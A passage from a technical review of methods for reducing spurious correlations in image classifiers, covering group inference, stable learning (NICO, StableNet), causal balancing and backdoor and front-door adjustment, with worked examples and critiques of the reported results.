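CHORD has the best result on Waterbirds, but it infers its groups and retrains the last layer on the validation images, without using their group labels. Those images have equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, whereas CCDB and FG-CCDB learn from the biased training set. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when the held-out images are better balanced than the training images, so part of CHORD's lead could come from the balanced data. Deep feature reweighting is the fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of held-out images, though with their groups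 recorded, and CHORD matches it on Waterbirds.

CelebA is a better test of group inference, because its validation images are about as biased as its training images. CHORD and FG-CCDB perform equally well on this dataset, and both match the methods that use recorded groups. When Li and colleagues replaced the divisions proposed by the six other networks with random ones of the same size, CHORD's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the proposed divisions are informative. On CheXpert chest X-rays, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, while group DRO with recorded groups reached 74.5%.

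A method can reach high worst-group accuracy without finding the annotated attribute. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) examined this without changing the networks' weights. They split a network's internal activations into a small number of recurring components and calculated how the activations would have to change to correct each mistake. A component is a likely shortcut if corrections tend to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly predicted that class.

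On Waterbirds, the components had an average correlation of 0.39 with the recorded background. On CelebA, the average correlation with gender was only 0.16, and no component exceeded 0.4. Suppressing the components nevertheless improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The network may use several visual cues that partly overlap with gender, or the method may be unable to represent gender as a single component. In either case, weights based on a biased network balance whatever that network has learned to use, which can differ from the attribute recorded in the dataset.

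## Balancing learned features and latent covariates

The methods so far balance one attribute, which either an annotator or a biased network supplies. Stable learning instead balances all features of an image, so that none predicts any other. Water then no longer predicts ducks, and nobody has to decide which of the two is spurious. A second family of methods infers the spurious content of each image by comparing several datasets, and then matches images on it.

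### Every feature as a treatment

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, describe each example by p binary features. Some are core features, such as the ears, nose and whiskers of a cat, but the analyst does not know which. An environment is one joint distribution of features and labels. Kuang and colleagues assume that, once the core features are known, the others add nothing, and that this relation is the same in every environment:

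P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C)

Kuang and colleagues apply covariate balancing to each feature in turn. When feature j is the treatment, examples with x_j = 1 are the treated group, examples with x_j = 0 are the untreated group, and the other features are the covariates. A single set of weights has to serve all p comparisons, so they minimise

Σ_j ‖mean_w(x₋ⱼ | x_j = 1) − mean_w(x₋ⱼ | x_j = 0)‖²

where mean_w is a weighted average and x₋ⱼ stands for all features except j. Water should be as common in pictures with whiskers as in pictures without them, and so on for every pair.

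With unlimited data, weights of 1/P(x) solve the problem. They give each of the 2^p combinations of features the same total weight, which makes all the features independent. The label is then independent of the spurious features too, because

P(Y | S) = Σ_c P(Y | c) P(c | S) = Σ_c P(Y | c) P(c) = P(Y)

Joint balancing makes Y and S independent directly. Here the objective does not include the label, and the result depends on the assumption about C and S. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because its colours depend on the labels and so help to predict which labels were flipped. If colour matches the label 75% of the time, colour alone still predicts 70% of labels correctly after digit and colour are made independent.

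The ideal weights also require every combination of features to occur, a positivity condition on all features at once. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, while the largest simulated training sets in the paper have 4,000 examples. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that exact weights cannot be attained when p is large.

Minimising the sum is less demanding because it compares only two features at a time, but it can miss dependence among three. For example, if a dataset contains only the feature combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110, in equal numbers, every pair of features is balanced and the sum is zero, yet the first two features determine the third. If those two are core features and the label is 1 when they differ, a spurious third feature still predicts the label perfectly.

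The full method compresses the features with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter code, and balances the compressed version while fitting a logistic regression. In simulations with 20 to 80 features, its error varied less across test sets than that of ordinary logistic regression. In some of the simulations, the probability of keeping an example depended on whether its spurious features matched the label. The researchers point out that this selection on both Y and S breaks their own assumption, but the method still helped.

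### NICO and batch balancing

To test the idea on photographs, He, Shen and Cui collected NICO, a dataset of nearly 25,000 images of 19 kinds of animals and vehicles (*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, 2019). They searched Google and Bing for each class together with a context, such as a cat on snow, and kept nine or ten contexts per class, 188 in all. Researchers can leave some contexts out of training, or make one much more common than the rest. Some contexts describe the object itself rather than its background, as in "white bear" or "climbing monkey".

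He and colleagues measure how far the training and test images of a class differ by dividing the difference in each feature's mean by that feature's standard deviation. This is close to a standardised mean difference, with training and test sets in place of treatment groups. In datasets drawn from ImageNet, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with a class's test error.

The CNBB network applies the sum from Kuang and colleagues to the 50 features of its last hidden layer. An extra loss term pushes each feature towards −1 or 1 so that it can act as a treatment. For every batch, the researchers hold the network fixed while they find balancing weights, then update the network with the weighted loss. They also penalise the squares of the balancing weights to stop them from concentrating on a few images. A very large penalty makes the weights equal, so they no longer balance the features.

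CNBB was slightly more accurate than the same network without balancing. The gain was 0.3 points when training and test contexts had the same mix, which could easily be chance with 2,000 test images. In three settings with different contexts at test time, the average gain was between 1.2 and 1.5 points. When the test contexts were all new and one context dominated training by five to one, accuracy was 35.0% with CNBB and 33.7% without balancing.

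### StableNet

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to larger networks. Its method, StableNet, also removes nonlinear dependence, which a comparison of means can miss. For example, if A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B = A², their correlation is zero even though A determines B.

Two features are independent only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. StableNet checks a random sample of functions of the form

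h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. These functions are called random Fourier features. With five functions u for feature z_i and five functions v for feature z_j, there are 25 covariances, and the sum of their squares measures the dependence between the two features. StableNet chooses non-negative weights with an average of 1 to minimise the total over all pairs:

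Σ_{i<j} ‖Cov_w(u(z_i), v(z_j))‖²

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion is a more thorough measure, but it would require too much computation for large networks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) do use it for recommender systems in *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*.

Unlike an ordinary weighted covariance, the printed formula for Cov_w multiplies both functions by the weight before computing their covariance, so the weight enters squared. Suppose two features take the values −1 and 1 equally often and agree in 90% of images. Setting their ordinary weighted covariance to zero reduces the weighted agreement to 50%, as independence requires, but setting the printed version to zero reduces it only to 75%. The released code may use the ordinary form.

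A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer, which make 130,816 pairs and, with five functions each, about 3.3 million covariances. A single batch has far too few images to balance all of these, and learning weights for the whole dataset at once would take too much memory. StableNet therefore keeps several saved blocks of features and weights, each the size of a batch, and repeats four steps:

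1. Combine the features of the new batch with the saved blocks.
2. Adjust the new batch's weights to reduce dependence in the combined set, leaving the saved weights fixed.
3. Update the network with the weighted loss on the new batch.
4. Replace each saved block with α times its old values plus (1 − α) times those of the new batch.

The larger a block's α, the more slowly it changes. Because the fourth step averages row by row, each saved row blends features from unrelated images. With α = 0.9, the standard deviation of a saved feature settles at about 23% of the original, so the blocks hold less information than the same number of real images. In tests on NICO, the blocks mainly made the results less variable, and accuracy rose only slightly.

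Zhang and colleagues used NICO and three other datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and MNIST-M contains digits on patches of photographs. They tested the networks on styles, collections or contexts that were missing from the training data, either entirely or for the class being tested. RSC, in the table below, is an existing method that suppresses the features a network relies on most.

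| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | RSC | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, similar amounts from each source | 79.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| VLCS, similar amounts from each source | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| PACS, one source dominant | 72.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| VLCS, one source dominant | 61.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| PACS, sources also vary by class | 39.0 | 39.5 | 45.1 |
| VLCS, sources also vary by class | 73.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
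| NICO, contexts vary by class | 51.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| MNIST-M, misleading backgrounds | 66.1 | 65.1 | 75.5 |

StableNet beat the ordinary network by about 5 to 9 points throughout. In the last row, each digit had one background in 95% of its training images, and that background was paired with a different digit in the test. The ordinary networks used a fixed training schedule, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that a wider search for settings could have narrowed the gap. StableNet was not compared with CNBB because CNBB's extra loss term badly harmed ResNets. On NICO, StableNet did worse when it removed only linear correlations, which supports using the random functions.

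### Limited data and mixed features

According to *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021), stable learning with perfect weights and unlimited data can find the smallest set of variables that predicts the outcome as well as the full set does, and discard the rest.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers weights that set the weighted mean of every feature and the weighted covariance of every pair of features to zero. For p features, this takes p(p + 1)/2 equations, plus one to fix the total weight. With 512 features, that is more than 131,000 equations, about five times the number of images in NICO. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, enough for at most 97 features. With fewer images than equations, there is usually no exact solution, and even an exact solution would remove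 only linear correlations.

Even when learned features can be made independent, doing so can lower the effective sample size. Ears and whiskers, for example, occur together because both belong to cats, and separating them means giving large weights to the few pictures that show one without the other. This does not remove any spurious association. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) proposes SVI, which alternates between weighting the data and selecting a small set of variables, to avoid decorrelating core variables from one another. According to Yu and colleagues, SVI is slow, needs the labels to learn its weights, and assumes that the spurious variables are only weakly correlated with each other.

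Yu and colleagues instead learn ten sets of weights from different random starting points and average them. The equations above are linear in the weights, so an average of exact solutions is also a solution. The averaged weights are usually more even, because their sum of squares cannot exceed the average of the ten sets' sums of squares. Averaging reduces the random error in the weights but not any systematic error of the method that produced them.

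They tested this on simulated data in which the core variables were strongly correlated. DWR, shown in the table, minimises the squared weighted covariances between all pairs of variables.

| Mean prediction error across test environments | 1,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.393 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.375 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.409 |
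| SVI, averaged weights | 0.359 | 0.340 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR did much worse than unweighted regression, even with averaged weights. It did slightly better only with 15,000 examples and averaged weights. SVI with averaged weights had the lowest error at both sample sizes.

Another method in the study, SRDO, trains a classifier to distinguish real examples from artificial ones, in which each variable comes from a different randomly chosen example. From this it estimates the weight

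P(x₁) P(x₂) … P(x_p) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_p)

If the label and the spurious attribute were the only variables, this would be the joint-balancing weight. With hundreds of variables, the denominator is much harder to estimate.

Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that a network's features need not correspond to separate properties of the image. Suppose the bird type c and the background s each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the network has learned the features z₁ = c + s and z₂ = c − s. These are uncorrelated however strongly bird and background are associated, so a method that removes only linear correlations would change nothing. But they are not independent, because exactly one of them is zero for each image. Reweighting the images can make them independent only by keeping just those where c = s or just those where c = −s, and either choice makes bird and background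 perfectly associated.

This is an extreme example, and StableNet updates its features during training, which may help. Zhang and colleagues also tried networks designed to learn separate properties, but none beat an ordinary ResNet-18. CCDB does not need independent features, because it only matches each class to the whole dataset.

### Inferring a latent covariate

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, try to separate the spurious content from the class before balancing. They assume the anti-causal graph Y → X ← S, with an association between Y and S that varies from one environment to another. S is now a latent covariate, a list of n unrecorded numbers that might describe colour or style. The image is

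X = f(Y, S) + noise

and f is the same everywhere. The method needs labelled images from several known environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, but no record of S.

The researchers infer S with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder estimates S from an image and its label, and the decoder reconstructs the image from S and the label. Because the decoder already has the label, S only has to carry the rest of the information. The VAE also learns the distribution of S for every class in every environment, and Bayes' rule turns these distributions into class probabilities:

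P(Y = y | S) = P(S | y) P(y) / Σ_i P(S | i) P(i)

The list of these probabilities for all m classes is a propensity score that treats the label as the treatment. Wang and colleagues prove that it is a balancing score, as Rosenbaum and Rubin's propensity score is for two treatments.

To build a balanced batch, they start with random images from each environment. For each image they choose a other labels at random and add, from the same environment, the image of each chosen label with the closest propensity vector. If the matches are exact and label y originally had probability p given S, its new probability is

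[p + (1 − p) a/(m − 1)] / (a + 1)

Suppose there are ten digit classes and 90% of the red digits are sevens. One match per image lowers the sevens' share of red digits to 46%, four lower it to 19%, and nine lower it to 10%, which is full balance. Using more matches also brings in poorer ones, so Wang and colleagues used between one and five.

### What the environments can identify

Many different latent covariates could explain the same images. Wang and colleagues prove that a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the right one, apart from a linear mixing of the quantities that describe its distribution, if four main conditions hold:

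- Without the noise, each image would determine both its label and S.
- Within each class and environment, the n components of S are independent, and each follows a distribution from a standard family with k parameters. A normal distribution has two, its mean and variance.
- The noise has a known distribution that does not wipe out information about the underlying image.
- The parameters differ in enough ways across at least nk + 1 combinations of class and environment.

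The last condition limits the size of S. The number of combinations of class and environment must exceed nk, where n is the number of dimensions of S. TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, has ten classes and three environments, which make 30 combinations. If k = 2, then 2n must be below 30, so S can have at most 14 dimensions. Those 14 dimensions would have to describe everything about a picture except the species, including the lighting, the vegetation and the animal's pose. Even 14 dimensions may not be identifiable, because an environment that resembles another adds combinations without adding information.

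### The minimax theorem

In the balanced distribution, all classes are equally common and Y is independent of S. Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for this distribution has the lowest worst-case loss among classifiers that are optimal for some environment. They assume that Y and S stay independent in the balanced distribution once the image is known. They also assume that the environments are diverse, meaning that if Y and S are associated in one environment, its best classifier does worse than random guessing in another. The argument is then short:

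1. Guessing uniformly among m classes gives a loss of log m in every environment.
2. The balanced classifier never has a higher loss than this, because its loss is at most log m minus an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative.
3. By the diversity assumption, a classifier from an environment with an association has a loss above log m somewhere, so its worst case is worse.

This guarantee is weak, since it only ensures that the balanced classifier does no worse than guessing. The diversity assumption is also hard to reconcile with the first identifiability condition. If there were almost no noise, every image would reveal its class, and the best classifier from any environment would be nearly perfect in all of them. The theorem therefore applies only if images are ambiguous enough for the background to affect the best prediction.

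### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of seven datasets on which researchers train a network in some environments and test it in another. The table shows accuracy with ordinary and balanced batches for empirical risk minimization (ERM) and for CORAL, a method that makes the means and covariances of the features similar across environments.

| Dataset | Dimensions of S | ERM (%) | ERM, balanced (%) | CORAL (%) | CORAL, balanced (%) |
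|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 66.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 16 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 7 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| PACS | 10 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 64 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 14 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | 64 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 |

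Balanced CORAL had the best average of the methods compared, but nearly all of its gain over ordinary CORAL comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, balancing raises CORAL's average only from 70.1% to 70.2%, and ERM's from 69.1% to 69.6%.

The method works well on coloured digits. When the association between colour and label reversed at test time, accuracy in the two-class version rose from 10% to 38% with ERM and to 57% with CORAL. The maximum possible without using colour is 75%. In a ten-class version, accuracy with ERM rose from 14% to 70%. Colored MNIST does not fit the theory exactly, because some labels are flipped and cannot be determined from the image. The method can therefore work even when its assumptions do not fully hold.

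Wang and colleagues attribute the results on photographs to the number of dimensions they could identify. Balancing helped on OfficeHome and DomainNet, which have 65 and 345 classes, and hurt on VLCS, which has five. It also helped slightly on PACS, which has only seven classes, so the number of classes does not fully explain the results.

Larger batches may also account for some of the improvement. The algorithm adds the matched images to the original batch, and on DomainNet it used five matches per image. If the researchers left the initial batch size unchanged, each update on DomainNet used six times as many images as ordinary training.

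## Backdoor adjustment inside the network

The methods so far change how much each training image counts. Another family leaves the data alone and changes the network, so that its output approximates backdoor adjustment with the whole image X as the treatment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here z is the context, such as an object's usual surroundings. Computing the sum requires a list of contexts, a probability for each, and a prediction for every pairing of image and context. Ordinary image datasets supply none of these, so researchers build substitutes.

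### Confounder dictionaries

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose vectors d₁, …, d_K to stand for the possible values of the confounder. Together they form a confounder dictionary.
2. Give each entry a prior probability P(d), usually 1/K.
3. Combine each entry with the image's features x, for instance by joining the two vectors, and compute a score for every class.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities and average them over the prior.

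Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) studied image-captioning networks in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*. Such a network may call a green apple red because most apples in its training captions are red. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to the dataset used to pre-train the network's image features, and their backdoor adjustment uses a dictionary of word vectors for 80 kinds of object.

CONTA, a segmentation method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the average mask of each class. A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object, so the average shows where objects of that class usually appear and in what shape. Because the training images have no masks, CONTA derives rough ones from a classifier, trains a segmentation network on them, and averages that network's masks for each class. It then retrains the classifier with a mixture of these averages as an extra input, and repeats the cycle two or three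 times.

In few-shot learning, a pre-trained network must learn new classes from one or five pictures each. In *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fill the dictionary with the average feature vector of each pre-training class. They also try splitting the features into blocks, such as eight of 64, and averaging the predictions across blocks. This averaging is hard to distinguish from an ordinary ensemble of classifiers.

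The captioning and few-shot methods both treat pre-training as the confounder. But every image in an experiment passes through the same pre-trained network, so pre-training has only one value and cannot create an association between two other variables. The pre-training classes and the blocks of features are parts of that one value rather than different values the confounder could take. Pre-training may well leave a network with misleading features, but that is a different problem from the confounding in the kidney stone data.

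*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) uses subsets of the training images instead of a dictionary. Human labels for the context can define the subsets, or the method can learn and update them during training.

### The normalised weighted geometric mean

An exact average requires a separate prediction for every dictionary entry, which is slow when there are thousands. The normalised weighted geometric mean avoids this by moving the average inside the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Write f_y(x, d) for the score of class y. The exact average is

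Σ_d P(d) · exp f_y(x, d) / Σ_i exp f_i(x, d)

A geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power P(d), instead of adding them. The softmax denominators are the same for every class, so they cancel when the results are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

exp(Σ_d P(d) f_y(x, d)) / Σ_i exp(Σ_d P(d) f_i(x, d))

which is the softmax of the average scores.

The approximation can be poor. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely contexts, and one class's score is 4 higher than the other's in the first context and 2 lower in the second. Its probabilities are 98.2% and 11.9%, which average 55.1%, but the average score difference of 1 gives a probability of 73.1%. The two results are closest when the context hardly changes the scores, which is also when adjustment matters least.

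If the scores are linear, so that f(x, d) = W₁x + W₂d, the average moves all the way to the dictionary:

Σ_d P(d)(W₁x + W₂d) = W₁x + W₂d̄, where d̄ = Σ_d P(d) d

The vector d̄ is the same for every image, so W₂d̄ only adds a constant to each class's score. Ordinary classifiers already have such constants, called biases, so with a fixed dictionary and a linear score, the adjusted network is an ordinary classifier.

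Yang and colleagues noticed that the average becomes a fixed vector. They let the dictionary weights depend on the captioning network's current state, although their causal graph gives no reason for it, in order to increase the model's "representation power". That state depends on the image. CONTA likewise weights each average mask by its similarity to the image's own mask. In the few-shot method, the scores become

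W₁x + (1/m) W₂ Σ_i P(aᵢ | x) x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the average feature vector of pre-training class aᵢ, m is the number of those classes, and P(aᵢ | x) is the pre-trained classifier's probability for the image.

The uniform prior contributes only the factor 1/m, which W₂ can absorb. The varying weights, P(aᵢ | x), restore the dependence on the image that adjustment is meant to remove. Yue and colleagues treat P(aᵢ | x) as part of the function that combines image and dictionary, which keeps the formula formally correct. Under either description, the computation adds a mixture of stored vectors, selected by their resemblance to the image, as an attention layer does. It also gives the classifier more information from pre-training, the supposed source of the bias.

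### A cow on grass

Even an exact average would run into a failure of positivity, because the background is part of the image. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. For a photograph x of a cow on grass, adjustment asks for

½ P(cow | x, grass) + ½ P(cow | x, sand)

For a photograph x with a grass background, P(cow | x, grass) is the ordinary prediction. P(cow | x, sand) would be the probability of a cow among photographs that match x in every pixel, including the grass, but have sand in the background. No such photographs can exist, so P(cow | x, sand) is undefined.

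A network given the features of x and the dictionary entry for sand will still return a number, but the training data do not determine it. Grass multiplies the odds of a cow by 19 in this dataset, which adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the log-odds, and sand subtracts the same amount. Suppose the cow is far away, so that its shape adds only 1, and that shape and background contribute separately. If each training image is paired with the entry for its own background, the 2.94 can come from the image features, the dictionary entry, or both.

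| Where the network attaches the background's effect | Log-odds with the grass entry | Log-odds with the sand entry | Adjusted probability of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entry | 3.94 | −1.94 | 73% |
| Half to each | 3.94 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Image features | 3.94 | 3.94 | 98% |

The last column uses the geometric mean. All three networks fit the training data equally well, since each gives this photograph a 98% probability of showing a cow when paired with the grass entry. Yet averaging removes the whole effect of the background from one network and none of it from another. The last row shows a network trained on the fixed average d̄ from the start. Because d̄ is the same for every image, only the image features can account for any difference between grass and sand.

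### Changing the features or the picture

The dictionaries contain masks, object names and visual features, all of which describe what the pictures show. If context instead meant something outside the picture, such as the annotator's expectations, the same image could occur with several contexts, and positivity might hold.

Another reply is to make the animal the treatment instead of the whole image, as Reddy and colleagues recommend. The probability of the label "cow" given a cow's shape and sand is well defined, because 5% of the cows stand on sand. This approach requires separate features for the animal and the background. A network with separate features could leave out the background ones, so most of the difficulty is in separating the features rather than in the averaging.

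Cutting out the cow and pasting it onto sand can also produce the missing picture. This creates a new image x′ and leaves P(cow | x, sand) undefined, but it gives the network examples of cows on sand. The method intervenes on the background S and assumes that pasting does not change the class or leave marks the network could use instead.

Researchers disagree about whether training on images with randomly replaced backgrounds counts as an intervention. Yue and colleagues describe artificial training images as physical interventions on the features. In *CouCE*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call random background replacement a data-level compensation, because nothing forces the network to ignore backgrounds. Choosing each new background at random, whatever the animal, does break the link between animal and background in the new images, much as random assignment does in a medical trial, although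 a network can still learn accidental associations from a finite sample.

Yue and colleagues also claim that their adjustment works better than adding artificial images. On miniImageNet, a standard few-shot dataset, with five pictures per class, their adjusted nearest-average classifier scored 78.4%, compared with 73.8% for a method that generates deformed images, but the same classifier scored 76.6% without adjustment. With one picture per class, the scores were 62.3% with adjustment, 57.6% with generated images and 55.9% with neither. The adjusted classifier and the image-generating method are two whole systems, so comparing their scores gives only weak evidence about adjustment itself.

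### The front-door alternative

When nobody can list the values of the confounder, backdoor adjustment is not available at all. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects it because pre-training datasets are often too large to access and divide into strata. A review, *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022), recommends front-door adjustment when the confounder cannot be represented explicitly. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) takes this approach to image features, with the graph

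X → Z → Y, with X ← U → Y

Z is now a mediator between image and label, like the biomarker in Gowda and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Front-door adjustment estimates the two arrows separately:

1. The effect of X on Z is P(z | x). The only backdoor path is X ← U → Y ← Z, which the collider Y blocks.
2. The effect of Z on Y is Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′). The backdoor path is Z ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for the image blocks it.

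Joining the two gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

The formula does not include U, but it is valid only if, in the causal graph, Z carries the whole effect of X and U influences Z only through X.

Positivity is again a problem if Z consists of features that a network computes from the image. The formula pairs the features z of one image with every other image x′, but P(y | z, x′) is defined only if x′ has exactly those features. For example, a photograph of a camel on sand never has the features of a photograph of a cow on grass. The features also cannot have mediated the image's effect on a label that an annotator assigned before the network existed.

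Yang and colleagues use a different mediator, 9,590 facts from the knowledge base ConceptNet, such as "apple is red". The network retrieves facts that match the picture and uses them to write the caption. The researchers added dictionaries to an existing captioning network, Up-Down. In the table, CIDEr-D measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Captioning network | CIDEr-D | Captions naming an absent object (%) | Accuracy on gender words (%) |
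|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 125.3 | 13.7 | 81 |
| With object names (backdoor) | 126.9 | 11.2 | 87 |
| With facts only | 126.5 | 12.3 | 83 |
| With facts and visual features (front-door) | 127.6 | 10.5 | 89 |
| Full method | 128.2 | 10.2 | 90 |

The errors associated with bias fell considerably. Yang and colleagues conclude that front-door adjustment works better than backdoor adjustment when the confounder is unobserved. But the front-door network also has outside facts and a trainable dictionary of 10,000 visual vectors with 1,000 numbers each. These ten million extra parameters could explain its advantage over the network with only the facts. The full method adds another dictionary for the words used to look up the facts. A fair test would need a dictionary of equal size with no causal role, which the comparison does not include.

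### Adjustment or extra capacity

As a control for CONTA, Zhang and colleagues gave the classifier the image's own predicted mask in place of the mixture of average masks. The table shows results for four existing segmentation methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs. Each score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

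| Overlap (%) | Original method | With the image's own mask | With CONTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 50.7 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| SEAM | 64.3 | 64.0 | 66.1 |
| IRNet | 63.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| DSRG | 61.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

Using the image's own mask made every method slightly worse, so the gain does not come from just adding a mask to the input. This is the best control in the early studies, but it does not isolate the effect of the adjustment. Average masks contain information about the usual shape and position of objects, which could help segmentation under any causal graph. The prior cannot be tested here either, because a uniform prior only divides the mixture by the number of classes, which the next layer can undo. Zhang and colleagues describe their approximation of the unobserved context as ill-posed.

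The few-shot study began with the finding that a larger pre-trained network did better on average but worse on test pictures unlike the few training examples. For instance, it labelled lions on yellow grass as dogs because most of the training dogs were on yellow grass. Adjustment raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on miniImageNet from 56.3% to 60.1% with one training picture per class, and from 76.4% to 78.0% with five. It helped on both easy and hard test pictures, but a generally better classifier would also improve on both.

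To test more directly whether the network relied on the object, Yue and colleagues measured the share of its strongest activations that fell inside the object's bounding box. With one training picture per class, this share rose only from 25.2% to 26.7% for the linear classifier, so less reliance on the background may explain only a small part of the gain in accuracy.

They also argue that an ordinary classifier trained on many pictures already approximates P(Y | do(X)), because the network can no longer trace features back to individual pictures. This does not always hold in practice. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained with ERM relies on the background despite having more than a thousand training images of each class.

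The shift towards the object was larger in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*. On one network, 69.7% of attention fell inside the bounding box with ordinary attention, 77.5% with subsets based on recorded contexts and 78.4% with learned subsets. On the other network, the shares were 55.4%, 58.2% and 58.8%. As with the estimated weights of Do and colleagues, the learned subsets did better than the recorded ones, so the gain probably does not come only from adjusting for the recorded context.

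### A background dictionary for image retrieval

CouCE, the 2026 method of Yuan and colleagues, retrieves pictures of the same bird species or car model as a query picture. It stores 2,048 recent feature vectors as a background dictionary. To keep the object itself out of the dictionary, it multiplies each feature by

w = σ(V_within / V_between − 1)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), V_within is the feature's variance within classes and V_between its variance between classes. Features that vary mostly within classes get a weight near 1 and count as background.

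This rule tends to exclude the backgrounds that cause the bias. In Waterbirds, a feature that is 1 for water and 0 for land averages 0.95 for waterbirds and 0.05 for landbirds, so V_within is 0.0475, V_between is 0.2025 and w is 0.32. A feature that identified the class perfectly would get 0.27, the lowest weight the formula allows. The rule thus treats the water feature almost like the bird but gives a background unrelated to the class a weight near 1, so the dictionary mostly collects backgrounds that could not mislead the classifier.

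For each image, CouCE mixes the dictionary entries, weighting each by its similarity to the image's features. Yuan and colleagues describe these weights as an approximation of P(b | m), the probability of a background b given the image's features m, although their adjustment formula uses P(b). Training then penalises overlap in direction between the mixture and the image's features. The network does not average over backgrounds to produce its final output, and it does not use the dictionary at test time. In practice, this part of CouCE is a regulariser, a penalty that limits which features the network can learn.

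On the CUB bird dataset, the nearest picture belonged to the right species for 71.1% of queries without the dictionary and 72.3% with it. Adding a module that randomly varies texture and lighting, and another penalty, brought the full method to 73.2%. Without the weights w, which restrict the dictionary to background features, the dictionary still reached 71.8%. It kept about half of its gain, which suggests that general regularisation accounts for a good part of the improvement. The test photographs also show birds in their natural habitats, where the background remains a useful clue, so a higher score does not imply that the network relies less on the background.

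## Assumptions needed when the confounder is unobserved

Balancing depends on four assumptions when neither the backgrounds in a set of photographs nor the hidden common cause U behind them was recorded. Most of these assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, which Kaddour and colleagues warn is often the case in causal machine learning.

1. The spurious attribute S blocks every path that U opens. If U is the website that supplied a photograph, it may affect the lighting as well as the background, and balancing the backgrounds leaves the path through the lighting open. The training data cannot test this. As Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, point out, unconfoundedness is compatible with any distribution of the observed data.
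2. The image reveals S. Images and labels alone do not show how often an inferred attribute is wrong, but a small sample with recorded attributes does. With 500 such images, an estimated error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
3. The inferred attribute carries no core information, apart from what S itself reveals about the class. Images and labels cannot establish this without a further assumption about which feature is the core one.
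4. Every class has some bias-conflicting examples. With a recorded attribute, anyone can count them. With an inferred one, the count can mislead. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water, and the inferred background is wrong for 10% of the images. A tenth of the waterbirds then appear to be on land, and balancing gives these misread pictures large weights.

### Errors in the inferred attribute

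Suppose a training set has two classes of equal size, and 95% of the examples are bias-aligned, meaning they have the usual attribute for their class. Suppose also that the inferred attribute is wrong for a random 10% of the examples.

| Share of all examples | Appears aligned | Appears conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Truly aligned | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Truly conflicting | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Of the examples that appear aligned, 99.4% are aligned. Of those that appear conflicting, 67.9% are also aligned, because aligned examples outnumber conflicting ones 19 to 1 and some are misclassified. Balancing gives each apparent group half the weight, so the truly aligned share becomes (99.4% + 67.9%)/2, or about 84%. Balancing on the true attribute would make it 50%. The share would be 58% with an error rate of 1%, 75% with 5% and 91% with 20%.

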